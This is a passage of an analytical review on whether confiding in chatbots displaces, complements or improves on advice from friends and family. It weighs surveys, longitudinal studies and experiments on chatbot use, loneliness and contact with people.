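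The chatbot replaced a conversation only if those people would eventually have called someone, and Varadarajan and colleagues say that their data can't show whether they would have. They also cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenient it would be. An employee who always avoids bothering her sister never finds out that her sister wouldn't have minded. The same problem arises when people use a chatbot because of the hour. A sister who is working on Tuesday night will be free on Wednesday, but by then the question may be settled.

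### Resource substitution theory

*Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, 2026) describes resource substitution theory, which holds that people benefit more from a resource when they have fewer others that could do the same job. The usual example is education. Discrimination gives women less access than men to other sources of income and status, so the same amount of education should improve women's health more. Applied to chatbots, the theory predicts that someone with no confidants will gain more than the employee, who has three.

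Campos-Castillo and colleagues point to patterns of use that fit this view. In a survey of young people from sexual and gender minorities, those who were transgender or nonbinary, a group that often faces discrimination from family, were more likely than the others to have talked to a chatbot as a friend for several days or longer. But greater use does not show greater benefit, and the researchers say it is still "unknown" whether the predicted benefits occur.

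A rival theory, resource multiplication, holds that advantages increase each other's effect. *Making it to the Academic Path in a Tracked Education System* attributes both this theory and resource substitution to Ross and Mirowsky. Under resource multiplication, the employee might get more from a chatbot than an isolated person would, because her colleague can tell her which parts of its answer are wrong. Kraut and Kiesler's finding that the early internet helped people who already had support the most fits this theory better. Research on education and health supports both theories. *Intergenerational educational mobility and intrinsic capacity in later life* found that getting more education than one's parents was associated with slightly larger benefits in old age for poorer people than for richer ones. *Educational attainment inequalities in depressive symptoms in more than 100,000 individuals*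 found that men in central and eastern Europe benefited more from education than women, the reverse of the standard example.

Even if substitution is right, power-dependence theory, which Campos-Castillo and colleagues also discuss, points to a risk. It holds that people depend more heavily on a source when they have fewer alternatives, so the shortage that makes a chatbot valuable also makes it hard to ignore or give up. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 16.3% said that AI was the only support they used, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with about half of the whole sample. Compensation is most plausible for these people, but they have nobody else to notice if the chatbot gives them bad advice.

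*Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China. Those who relied on AI most for emotional support and company reported the least support from people, as one would expect if they were using chatbots to make up for a lack of it. They also sought support from people least, as one would expect if chatbots had replaced it. A survey taken at one point in time does little to settle which explanation is right.

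### Whether the rehearsal replaces the performance

An employee who has typed out her grievance to a chatbot may feel calmer and never call anyone. The best evidence for this worry comes from *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment run with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those assigned impersonal topics. The researchers asked people whom they would prefer to talk to and did not track whom they actually talked to. Still, the change followed from a few minutes a day with a general-purpose chatbot that had not been set up to give emotional support.

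The training experiments don't answer the objection that people may settle for the simulation instead of having the real conversation. Participants in Shaikh and colleagues' study argued better after practice, but the researchers had arranged the argument, so no one could choose to skip it.

Whether rehearsing with a chatbot replaces the real conversation depends on what the conversation is for. Only the manager can apologise for Tuesday or change the employee's deadlines, so a chatbot can't do this for her. But if she wants sympathy or an opinion from her sister, she may already have had both from the chatbot before she would have called. Rehearsal seems fairly safe when the user needs something that only the other person can give, and much less safe when she needs advice, which is the case that matters for reality-testing. Stopping at rehearsal isn't always a loss, since she might draft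 a furious resignation letter, read it back and decide not to send it.

Rehearsing with a chatbot can also change the conversation that follows. The young man who apologised after the chatbot sided against him told Liu and Ishfaq that its agreement had made him more confident at other times, and that he would tell the other person they could ask it too. Jimmie Manning, a professor of communication whom Haupt quotes, has seen young people show such answers to parents and partners as "receipts" that prove their point. The usual response is excuses or an eye-roll. A count of conversations would include these as cases where chatbots add to human conversation, but one person has come to the conversation with the chatbot's judgment of who is right.

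The view that chatbots add to human conversation needs evidence that users still bring a question to other people before making up their minds, or that they would never have discussed it with anyone otherwise. Evidence that users still talk to people is not enough. Researchers could test the view directly by finding people who are planning a particular difficult conversation, letting half of them rehearse it with a chatbot, and checking a month later who had held the conversation and whether anything the other person said had changed their minds.

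### Friends and family as poor checks

The argument that chatbots check ideas better than friends and family starts from the weaknesses of human advisers. People tend to have few confidants, who are usually similar to them and know one another. When something threatens a couple's sense that they agree, they work to restore it. Proponents also argue that discussion among similar people can make their judgement worse.

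In *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969), Moscovici and Zavalloni asked French school pupils for their opinions of President de Gaulle and of Americans, had them discuss the questions in small groups, and asked again. The pupils began mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans, and both attitudes were stronger afterwards. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie found the same effect among American adults in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They had people from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups of about six, with each group drawn from a single city. After talking to their neighbours, the Boulder residents gave more liberal answers in private and the Colorado Springs residents gave more conservative ones. Members of the same group also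 disagreed less with each other.

Psychologists usually give two explanations. When a group leans one way, most of the new arguments its members hear favor that side, and members who want the group's approval move a little further in the direction it admires. If the employee takes her quarrel to three colleagues who also dislike the manager, each can add a grievance she hadn't heard, and none will want to defend the manager. Her actual advisers pose less of this risk because she consults them one at a time and they have little in common.

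Advisers also hold back unwelcome opinions. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Rosen and Tesser found that people were more willing to pass on good news than bad, even to a stranger. A friend who thinks the employee brought the quarrel on herself has more to lose by saying so than a stranger would. The person asking may hold back as well, as the survey figure on fear of judgement suggests, and an adviser can't check what she leaves out. The employee has another reason to leave things out if her sister is likely to repeat them to their mother. The sister also has an interest in the rent, and she may know nothing about employment law or about whether the employee's headaches need a doctor.

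### Advice from something with no stake

On this view, a well-made chatbot would avoid most of the faults of advice from friends and family. It is trained on more law and medicine than a typical relative knows, risks no friendship by disagreeing and has no money at stake. Some users already see chatbots this way. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, interviewed seven people in South Korea who used chatbots heavily for everyday decisions. They preferred chatbots to human advisers on personal matters because they felt no social pressure or judgement. One found ChatGPT more consistent than people, whose advice might depend on when she asked. Another had discussed an old conflict with his academic adviser. A loyal friend might only have taken his side, but ChatGPT accepted some of his complaints and also pointed out that his confrontational reply went against the conservative ethics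 of Korean universities. He had not expected to hear both.

Two participants in Kim and colleagues' study show why the view is limited to "well-made" chatbots. Both asked a chatbot about impulse purchases. The woman who found ChatGPT more consistent than people already knew that her purchase was irrational, wanted to hear it from "another being", and didn't buy the item. The other participant asked a chatbot instead of his friends because he knew it would help him justify the purchase. People can also choose a friend for the answer they expect, but the friend may refuse to give it and is likely to remember earlier purchases.

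A chatbot can have no stake in a decision and still not be independent of the user. Karthik Sarma, a physician and AI scientist quoted by Haupt, would value a best friend's opinion on whether to propose to a partner but give a chatbot's little weight, because it has no position of its own and a user who has shaped the conversation for long enough is consulting something "more of a mirror". If he is right, the first explanation of group polarization could apply to one person using a chatbot, since a chatbot that picks up the user's leaning can keep supplying new arguments for it. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants described something similar. The chatbot would take up the tone she came with and give her an extreme answer, which she then had to argue back towards the middle while she was still upset. The chatbot also has nothing to gain from the employee's resignation, but its maker may gain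 if she keeps using it. Shi and colleagues argue that companies that measure success by time spent and return visits have an incentive to make their chatbots agreeable.

The privacy and wide knowledge that chatbots offer also have drawbacks. The employee's mother won't hear about the quarrel from a chatbot, but one young man routinely hid the list of his past conversations because he was afraid that people near him would see it. A young woman in the same study used a chatbot to research her medication and later stopped taking it. She told her doctor that she would do some research but didn't mention using a chatbot, so the doctor couldn't respond to what it had said.

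Supporters of the view that chatbots check ideas better therefore have to show that chatbots object more often than friends and family when an objection is due, that users listen when they do, and that users then make better decisions than they would with the advisers they really have. Evidence that friends polarize, flatter and know little law is not enough, because chatbots may have the same faults or others. Experiments in which chatbots talked people out of some of their belief in conspiracy theories bear on the second point, and experts' ratings of chatbots' advice bear on the third. The comparison must also use the chatbots that people, including the man with the impulse purchases, actually choose. Even if chatbots did better, that would not answer the complaint that the sister loses something when nobody asks her.

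### Where the views divide

The displacement, complement and better-check views give different answers to the following factual questions:

- **What would the user have done without the chatbot?** The displacement view expects that she would often have asked someone, and the complement view that she would have asked nobody or still asks them now.
- **Do people who use chatbots for personal matters come to talk to others less over months or years?** A falling preference for human support suggests that they might, but it isn't a measure of contact.
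- **When they do talk to someone, is the question still open?** The complement view fails if they mostly report decisions they have already made.
- **Does a chatbot object when an independent person would?** The better-check view needs it to do so at least as often as the user's real friends, who are themselves inclined to keep quiet.
- **What happens to the user's belief when the chatbot agrees or disagrees?** An objection is of little use if she can reword the question until it goes away.
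- **Are the decisions better?** Advice can look good to an expert and still leave out the fact that the sister would have remembered.
- **Who gains and who loses?** Resource substitution predicts the largest benefit for people with the fewest advisers, and resource multiplication predicts it for people who already have good ones.

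## What surveys show about asking chatbots and asking people

Opinion surveys show how many people take personal matters to chatbots, whom people say they would rather talk to, and how much they keep from others. They provide much weaker evidence of what people would have done without the chatbot, which the displacement view depends on.

### How many people ask chatbots about personal matters

Elon University and the polling firm YouGov carried out one of the most detailed surveys on the subject, *The Rise of AI Companions*, in May 2026. YouGov surveyed 4,031 American adults who use the internet and found that 27% had used an AI model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, which include getting advice on relationships or life choices, discussing their feelings, finding company when lonely and amusing themselves. The researchers call this group "AI companion users", although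 83% of them had used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. The label covers people who discuss their marriage with ChatGPT every night as well as people who used it once for amusement.

Among other surveys, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring reality-testing, because its category of personal and emotional support includes talking through problems and asking for help with decisions. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup survey that counted young people who had asked AI for advice, which could be personal or practical. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) covers only emotional support.

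Three more studies concern mental health, mostly defined broadly enough to include everyday troubles. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked about advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) asked how often people use AI for mental health concerns in a typical week. In *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, Gawel (2026) describes a study that covered emotional support and advice on coping.

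| Survey | Base | Date | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise of AI Companions* | US adult internet users | May 2026 | Any of seven personal or social uses, including amusement | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults under 30 | February 2026 | Getting emotional support from chatbots | About 20% |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Regular users of AI models, from a survey of 2,000 UK adults | December 2025 | Personal and emotional support, including help with decisions | 31% |
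| Gallup, reported by Gault | More than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Published November 2026 | Asking AI for advice | 68% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | November 2025 | Ever asking a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% |
| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 | October 2025 | Using AI for mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week | 35.3% |
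| Study described by Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Published November 2026 | Any help with mental health | Nearly a third |

These figures can't be averaged or used to show a trend. One of the two American mental health surveys found a larger share using AI in a typical week than the other found had ever used it. Age may explain some of this, since one survey covered adults up to 49 and the other included no one over 21. The samples also came from different sources. McBain and colleagues used a panel that the research organisation RAND builds from random samples of postal addresses. Ueda and colleagues used a commercial online panel, whose members probably spend more time with computers than most people do, and they warn against treating their results as national estimates. Their invitation didn't mention AI, so the survey is unlikely to have attracted people with strong feelings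 about it.

There is better evidence that this kind of use is growing. McBain's team had run a similar survey in 2024, with slightly different wording, in which 13.1% of young people said they had asked AI for mental health advice. The title of the Oxford announcement also describes an increase, but its survey was taken only once, so it can't show a change over time.

AI companies also publish figures, which need more caution because the companies are describing their own products. According to Newsday, OpenAI says that "self-expression", a category that includes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2026, to 9% of all ChatGPT messages. A share of messages is a poor guide to how many people use ChatGPT this way. If an employee asks it a hundred questions about spreadsheets and one important question about her manager, only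 about 1% of her messages are personal.

### How the base changes the message

In the Elon survey, YouGov asked the 1,000 companion users whether, in general, they would rather have a conversation with AI or with friends or family. Most (59%) preferred friends or family, while 27% valued both similarly, 11% preferred AI and 3% didn't know.

In YouGov's survey, one in nine AI companion users would rather talk to AI than to friends and family. They make up about 3% of American adult internet users, and slightly less of all American adults, since some are not online. Of every 1,000 adult internet users, about 270 are companion users. About 160 of these would rather talk to friends and family, about 73 value both, and about 30 prefer AI. YouGov did not ask the other 730. A few of them might also prefer AI, but they had either not used it for any of the seven purposes or hardly used it at all.

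The base can also be too wide if it includes people who never use chatbots for personal conversations. They have little reason to prefer ChatGPT to a friend or relative, so counting them lowers the share who prefer AI. Half of the companion users agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. If everyone who preferred AI belonged to that half, they would make up 22% of it. The true share among people who use chatbots as the employee does could therefore be up to twice the published one.

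The same arithmetic applies to several other findings:

| Finding | Share of the people it describes | Share of a wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather have a conversation with AI | 11% of companion users | 3% of US adult internet users |
| Told nobody about asking a chatbot for mental health advice | 63.3% of young people who had asked | 12% of all young people |
| See a mental health professional less often since starting to use AI | 28.4% of AI users who had ever seen one | 8% of everyone surveyed |
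| Want relationship advice from Claude | About 12% of those seeking personal guidance | Less than 1% of Claude users |

Which column to use depends on who is asking. For a mother who knows that her son talks to a chatbot about his moods, the relevant figure is 63.3%, because he belongs to that group. A head teacher who wants to know how many pupils are in this position needs the 12%. Readers can easily mistakenly apply the larger figure to the people in the other column, because press reports and even researchers' own summaries often say only once which group a percentage is based on, and then write "users" or "people".

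### Whom people prefer, and whom they ask

The preference for friends and family is about conversation in general, so it doesn't show whom someone would ask about a particular problem. The employee may love talking to her sister and still ask ChatGPT about the quarrel, because it is late or because she knows what her sister will say. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, 53% of companion users also said that they go to AI for advice about dealing with someone difficult or an awkward situation. Since only 11% prefer AI in general, most of those who ask it for such advice must like talking to people at least as much as talking to AI.

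People tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, and the researchers in effect presented the statement "I turn to AI when I need advice". Agreeing with it also doesn't show how often people turn to AI, or whom else they turn to. When asked about specific subjects, 29% said they had used AI to talk about problems in their personal relationships and 26% about problems in their work relationships. The second figure, which describes the employee's situation, amounts to about 7% of adult internet users.

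Ueda and colleagues asked 1,805 people to choose up to three sources of support that they usually turn to for mental health concerns. Family was chosen 1,078 times and friends 1,046 times. General AI tools were chosen 343 times and chatbots made for mental health 111 times, which put AI below counsellors, search engines and social media. Another 13.1% of people said they usually turn to no one. The paper's summary describes nearly 60% of people as turning "first" to family and to friends, but the two totals add up to more than the number of people in the survey, so they must include second and third choices. A question that allowed only one answer would hide the fact that someone turns to ChatGPT as well as to her sister and a friend.

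People may also use chatbots despite believing that this is bad for them, or at least for others. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 39% of American adults think chatbots mostly harm lonely people who turn to them for support, while 19% think they mostly help. Among adults under 30, 49% think they do more harm, although this age group is more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support. The survey of 3,488 people in June 2026 measured opinion, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It suggests, however, that disapproval won't stop people from using them. Some people may think chatbots are bad for lonely people but not consider themselves lonely.

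Scott Criqui, a human resources executive quoted in Newsday, shows how much a person's habits can differ from their preferences. He created an AI coach by uploading a statement of his values and his personality test results. He uses it to check big career decisions, but wonders whether he relies on it when he could be asking friends and co-workers. "I can go and talk to other humans", he said. "I had to remind myself to do that." If a pollster asked Criqui whether he would rather talk to people, he might well say yes. It would be better to ask him how many of his last five career decisions he discussed with someone before making them.

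### What people tell a chatbot and nobody else

In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users said they tell AI things they would not tell other people. Taken literally, this points away from chatbots displacing conversations with people, although it sounds like strong evidence that they do. If an employee would never have told anyone that she cried in the office toilets, telling a chatbot doesn't replace a conversation with her sister.

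The written answers collected for *The Rise of AI Companions* show that this 39% covers many different situations. One woman argues with her boyfriend about how often they should be intimate. She never discusses this with friends but writes her thoughts to ChatGPT, which she says validates her feelings "with reasoning". An autistic respondent who rarely tells people about the diagnosis uses AI to interpret conversations and plan replies, which may well make talking to people easier. Another person tells AI mostly negative things about people they know and gets advice on getting along better with them. A fourth can cry to it "instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family". This last answer comes closest to describing a chatbot replacing people, since the husband is presumably available, but the respondent might previously have cried alone.

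People who say that they would not tell anyone else are describing their lives with a chatbot available. One respondent tells AI "how depressed I really am" and puts on "a fake smile" for friends and family so that they won't worry. Without the chatbot, this person might have gone on hiding it, or the strain might eventually have led to a conversation with a friend. A survey can't show which would have happened. Either way, the friends don't know about the depression, so they can't help now or realize that they may have missed a chance to.

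McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody that they had done so. They may still have talked to someone about the problem itself. A girl could have told her mother everything about the argument that upset her without mentioning that she had already discussed it with ChatGPT. Of the same group, 28.0% had told a friend that they had asked a chatbot, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. It is hard to say whether this is unusually secretive, because the researchers know of no directly comparable figure for how many young people tell their parents about mental health care from a human being.

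Not mentioning the chatbot can still make it harder for other people to check what it said. If the employee tells her sister that the manager has shown "a pattern of undermining behaviour", the sister may think the employee reached this view after months of watching the manager at work. If the sister knows that the phrase came from ChatGPT on Tuesday night, she can ask what the employee told it. About 12% of Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked a chatbot for mental health advice and told nobody, and more than half of those who ask for such advice do so less than once a month.

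### Whether people ask others less

Among these surveys, only Ueda and colleagues asked directly whether people's use of human help had changed. They put the question to the 511 people who used AI for mental health at least weekly and had ever seen a professional, such as a therapist or psychiatrist. Of these, 28.4% said they had seen professionals less often since starting to use AI, 57.3% about as often and 14.3% more often.

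Twice as many people reported a decrease as an increase, which is what the displacement view would predict. But most of the decrease came from people who were no longer in treatment:

| | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently seeing a professional (172 people) | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past (339 people) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users (83 people) | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
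| Other AI users (428 people) | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

People who have stopped seeing a therapist will naturally say they see one less. They may have stopped because ChatGPT seemed good enough, or because they recovered, moved house or lost their insurance. The question was about what had changed since they began using AI, not whether AI was the reason. Among people still in treatment, more had increased their visits than reduced them. This doesn't prove that AI use caused the increase, since someone going through a bad year may start using both more.

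The study's most worrying finding is that about half of heavy users saw professionals less often, twice the share among lighter users. This fits the idea that chatbots are replacing professionals, but losing a therapist might also lead someone to use chatbots heavily. There were only 83 heavy users, and all the answers rely on memory. Professionals are also a poor proxy for friends and family, because therapists cost money and require appointments, which gives people an extra reason to replace them. The answers don't show whether heavy users also talked less to friends and family.

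Some surveys compare people who use chatbots with people who don't. A study of 1,500 young American adults, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, found that chatbot users were more likely to talk to friends and family about some problems, although they should talk to people less if chatbots simply replaced human advisers. The surveys of professional help show a similar pattern. Ueda and colleagues found that about 40% of people who had ever seen a mental health professional used AI for mental health concerns every week, compared with about 24% of those who never had. McBain and colleagues found that 27.7% of young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor had asked a chatbot about it, compared with 19.2% of young people overall, and the association remained after they adjusted for age, sex, race and region.

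These results count against the idea that chatbot users have generally withdrawn from other people. They are weaker evidence that chatbots add to human conversation, because people with serious problems probably talk more to both chatbots and people. A woman whose marriage is in trouble, for example, may discuss it with her mother, her best friend, a counsellor and ChatGPT. She will appear in the data as a chatbot user who talks to people a lot, even though she might have talked to them more without ChatGPT. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare people with equally serious problems.

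In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gault reports that Gallup's researchers say they can't tell from the findings whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. The researchers are equally cautious about whether AI companionship supplements human relationships or replaces them.

Most people in these surveys who ask chatbots for advice have someone else to ask. In Gallup's survey of young people, about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, and 68% had asked AI for advice. Even if everyone without such a friendship had asked AI, they would make up only about a tenth of those who had. In Ueda and colleagues' survey, the 14.8% of people who had no close friends they could confide in were no more likely than others to use AI for mental health support, after adjustment for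 age, income, symptoms and other characteristics. A complete lack of confidants therefore can't explain most of this use. Compensation could still explain much of it, if those friends were unavailable at the time. Displacement is also at least possible for most of these users, because they have friends they could have talked to instead.

### What "I asked a chatbot instead" leaves out

Suppose a survey asked people whether they had ever asked a chatbot about a personal problem "instead of" a friend or relative, and 40% said yes. It would be natural to report that 40% of people had replaced a human conversation. But the employee could truthfully say yes in any of these situations:

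- She would have rung her sister that evening, and now she doesn't.
- She would have searched online for "how to tell if your boss wants you to quit".
- She would have lain awake and told nobody.
- She rings her sister the next day, before she has decided anything.
- She rings her sister the next day to say that she is resigning.

Only in the first case is a conversation with a person clearly lost. The word "instead" shows what she did on Tuesday night and which adviser she had in mind when she answered the survey, but not what she would otherwise have done or whether she had made up her mind by Wednesday.

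Asking people why they used AI helps a little in working out what it replaced. HealthDay reports a survey of Americans who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, in which 14% said they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit, 27% said they did not want to pay for one and 18% said they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Those who could not pay probably would not have seen a doctor anyway, so AI replaced no visit for them, though perhaps it replaced a search engine. Some of those who did not want to pay would have paid in the end. Those who were embarrassed might also have seen a doctor eventually, depending on how bad the symptom became. A pollster could easily count all three groups as using AI "instead of a doctor".

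A better question would ask about one real occasion: "Think of the last personal decision you discussed with a chatbot. Did you also discuss it with another person before you made up your mind?" People who answer no could then choose what they would most likely have done without the chatbot, such as asking a particular person, looking it up, waiting, or deciding alone. The words "before you made up your mind" limit the question to conversations that could still have changed the decision, which excludes telling a sister about it afterward. Asking about the last occasion is also better than asking whether people have "ever" done this, which counts someone who did it once in 2024 the same as someone who does it every evening.

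Answers about what people would have done without a chatbot would still be guesses, and probably rather poor ones. People who felt better after using a chatbot may forget how close they had been to calling someone. Others may name a friend because it sounds healthier than admitting that they would have told nobody. It would therefore be worth asking everyone, whether or not they use chatbots, a second question before any mention of AI: "Think of the last important decision you made. Whom or what did you consult before you decided?" If researchers asked the same people this every year, they could see whether chatbots replace friends and family on the list or are added to it. They would need to keep the interviewing consistent, given the trouble the General Social Survey had with its questions about confidants.

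## Whether using chatbots reduces contact with people

A single survey can show that people who talk to chatbots a lot see less of their friends, but it can't show which came first. Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people again months later, or by randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot and others to do something else. Results from these studies so far make it unlikely that using a chatbot for a few weeks seriously damages most people's social lives. A smaller or slower loss of contact remains possible, and there is very little evidence on whether people still bring their questions to each other.

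### Character.AI users a year later

Users of Character.AI talk to chatbots that play a part, such as a film hero, a therapist or a boyfriend. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the service. People with smaller circles of friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to use it mainly for company, and people who used it mainly for company reported lower well-being. Using the companions may have lowered their well-being, or they may have turned to the companions because they were already unhappy.

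The survey also provides a weak test of whether chatbots make up for a lack of friends. If they did, having a small social circle should have been less strongly linked to unhappiness among people who used Character.AI for company than among its other users. The researchers found no evidence of this. They also found that people's stated reasons for using chatbots were a poor guide to how they used them. Only 11.8% named company as their main reason, but 51.0% described their chatbots in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

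*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It then tested the central idea of social displacement theory, that heavy users are worse off because they spend less time with other people. The study used mediation analysis, a method for testing whether one thing is linked to another through a third.

The results are in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person and the average, and it lets researchers compare things they measured on different scales. The calculation has three steps:

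1. People who were one standard deviation higher on chatbot intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Intensity combined the hours people spent with chatbots, the number of chatbots they confided in and how far the habit had become part of their day.
2. People who were one standard deviation higher on time with others reported well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher.
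3. Multiplying the two gives −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02.

Each standard deviation of extra chatbot intensity was associated with well-being 0.02 standard deviations lower by way of time with other people, which is less than a twentieth of a point on the researchers' seven-point scale. Another −0.06 of the link between intensity and well-being did not run through time with others. That figure was not statistically significant, but it is more than twice as large as the part that was, so the paper's statement that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links is too strong. The −0.17 in the first step matters more for the question of contact. It is small, but it would be worth worrying about if it reflected cause and effect.

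The study can't show that using chatbots reduces contact with people, because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey. One woman might move to a new city in March, know nobody there and start spending her evenings on Character.AI. Another might discover Character.AI in March and gradually stop going out. A year later, both would report heavy use and little company. To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed to know how much time each woman spent with people at the start. They could then have checked whether heavy users lost more contact than light users who began with the same amount.

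The women in this example would also seem similar to an interviewer who met them late. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) covers 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. They had often turned to it because they lacked support from other people, and some then became less interested in dating people. Others said it had taught them to communicate better or to expect better treatment from a future partner.

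The Character.AI result is harder to interpret for two reasons. Half of the six well-being questions were about loneliness, belonging and support, so the second step partly links social contact with itself. The 439 people who returned were also not typical of the original group, since they had been lighter users and less happy at the start. Most of those who did not return had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure.

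### Four surveys over twelve months

A stronger design measures both chatbot use and social life in every survey. Folk and Dunn (2026) did this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveying more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 people completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn's definition of social use included asking a chatbot for advice on life decisions, as the employee does when she asks whether to resign, but also companionship and regular chats. The published results do not separate these uses.

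Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and the answers differed:

| | Did it predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did more chatbot use predict it four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling emotionally isolated (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Feeling less socially connected (a broader measure) | Yes | No |

The left-hand column shows the more consistent result. On both measures, people who felt cut off went on to use chatbots more, as would happen if the first woman in the Character.AI example were typical. Whether chatbot use then makes people feel more cut off depends on which measure one trusts. Answers to a single question can be swayed by passing moods and the way it is worded. The broader measure is more stable, so it may be more reliable, but it may also be slow to show a real change. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against firm conclusions.

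Their data also show, Hedrih reports, that people felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more. This is a small puzzle for the compensation account, because a breakup takes away the person many people consult most and so might be expected to increase chatbot use. Perhaps they called their friends instead, or perhaps too few participants went through a breakup for the researchers to see a change.

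Repeated surveys can't rule out every other explanation. Someone who is slowly becoming depressed may use a chatbot more in May and feel more isolated in September, even if the chatbot made no difference.

### Experiments on loneliness and social life

Random assignment deals with this problem, because people on the way to depression should be spread about equally across the groups. Three main experiments use it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the four-week ChatGPT experiment with 981 people that Shi and colleagues also used. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, started with 183 people, of whom 155 finished. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) studied 296 students in their first term at university.

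The meaning of an experiment's result depends on what the comparison group did and how small an effect the study was likely to detect. The last column below gives the smallest difference that each study had an 80% chance of detecting. These figures come from a standard calculation, which assumes groups of equal size where the sizes are not known. Adjusting for people's starting scores would lower the figures somewhat.

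| | Length | Chatbot group | Comparison group | Smallest difference it would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | ChatGPT, at least 5 minutes a day | Also ChatGPT, with a different topic or a different voice | About 0.2 standard deviations between topics or voices |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Replika, at least 10 minutes a day | Word games such as Wordle, at least 10 minutes a day | About 0.45 |
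| Li | 14 days | "Sam", a chatbot designed as a supportive friend | Texting a fellow student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal | About 0.4 |

If people's weekly hours with friends have a standard deviation of five hours, a study that can reliably detect only effects of 0.45 standard deviations (2.25 hours) or more could easily miss a loss of two hours a week.

Fang and colleagues ran the largest study, but it is the least informative about whether chatbots reduce contact with people. They varied whether people typed or talked to ChatGPT and whether the conversations were personal, and found that none of this significantly affected loneliness or time with other people. But everyone used ChatGPT, so if five minutes a day had reduced every participant's time with friends by the same amount, comparing the groups would not have revealed it. According to Guingrich and Graziano, an earlier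 version of the paper reported that participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Without a group that didn't use chatbots, the weather or the time of year could explain these changes just as well.

The participants who chose to use ChatGPT more than they had to did consistently worse. Although this result comes from an experiment, the researchers did not assign people to the extra use, so it is the same kind of evidence as the Character.AI survey. In the same experiment, Shi and colleagues found that preferences shifted towards AI, but researchers detected no change in contact with people. Four weeks may be too short for a shift in preferences to affect contact, or people may keep seeing their friends but tell them less.

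Guingrich and Graziano's comparison of Replika with word games is more relevant to the question. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or how people thought their daily task affected their relationships. Halfway through, the Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company and support than the people playing games, the opposite of what one would expect if a chatbot satisfied the need for people. This difference had disappeared by the last day.

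The null result is evidence only against large effects. Suppose using Replika raised the intensity of a person's chatbot use by one standard deviation, and the −0.17 from the Character.AI survey was entirely causal. Time with other people would then fall by 0.17 standard deviations. An experiment of this size would have had less than a 20% chance of detecting that fall, and would have needed about 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance.

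The participants were also unlike people who seek out a companion. Four weeks after the study, only 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, while 62% of the players had kept playing the word games. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot removes the selection effect, but it also brings in people who don't much want one. Chandra and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, described by Guingrich and Graziano, that has the same limitation. They asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for five weeks while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group came to like spending time with other people more.

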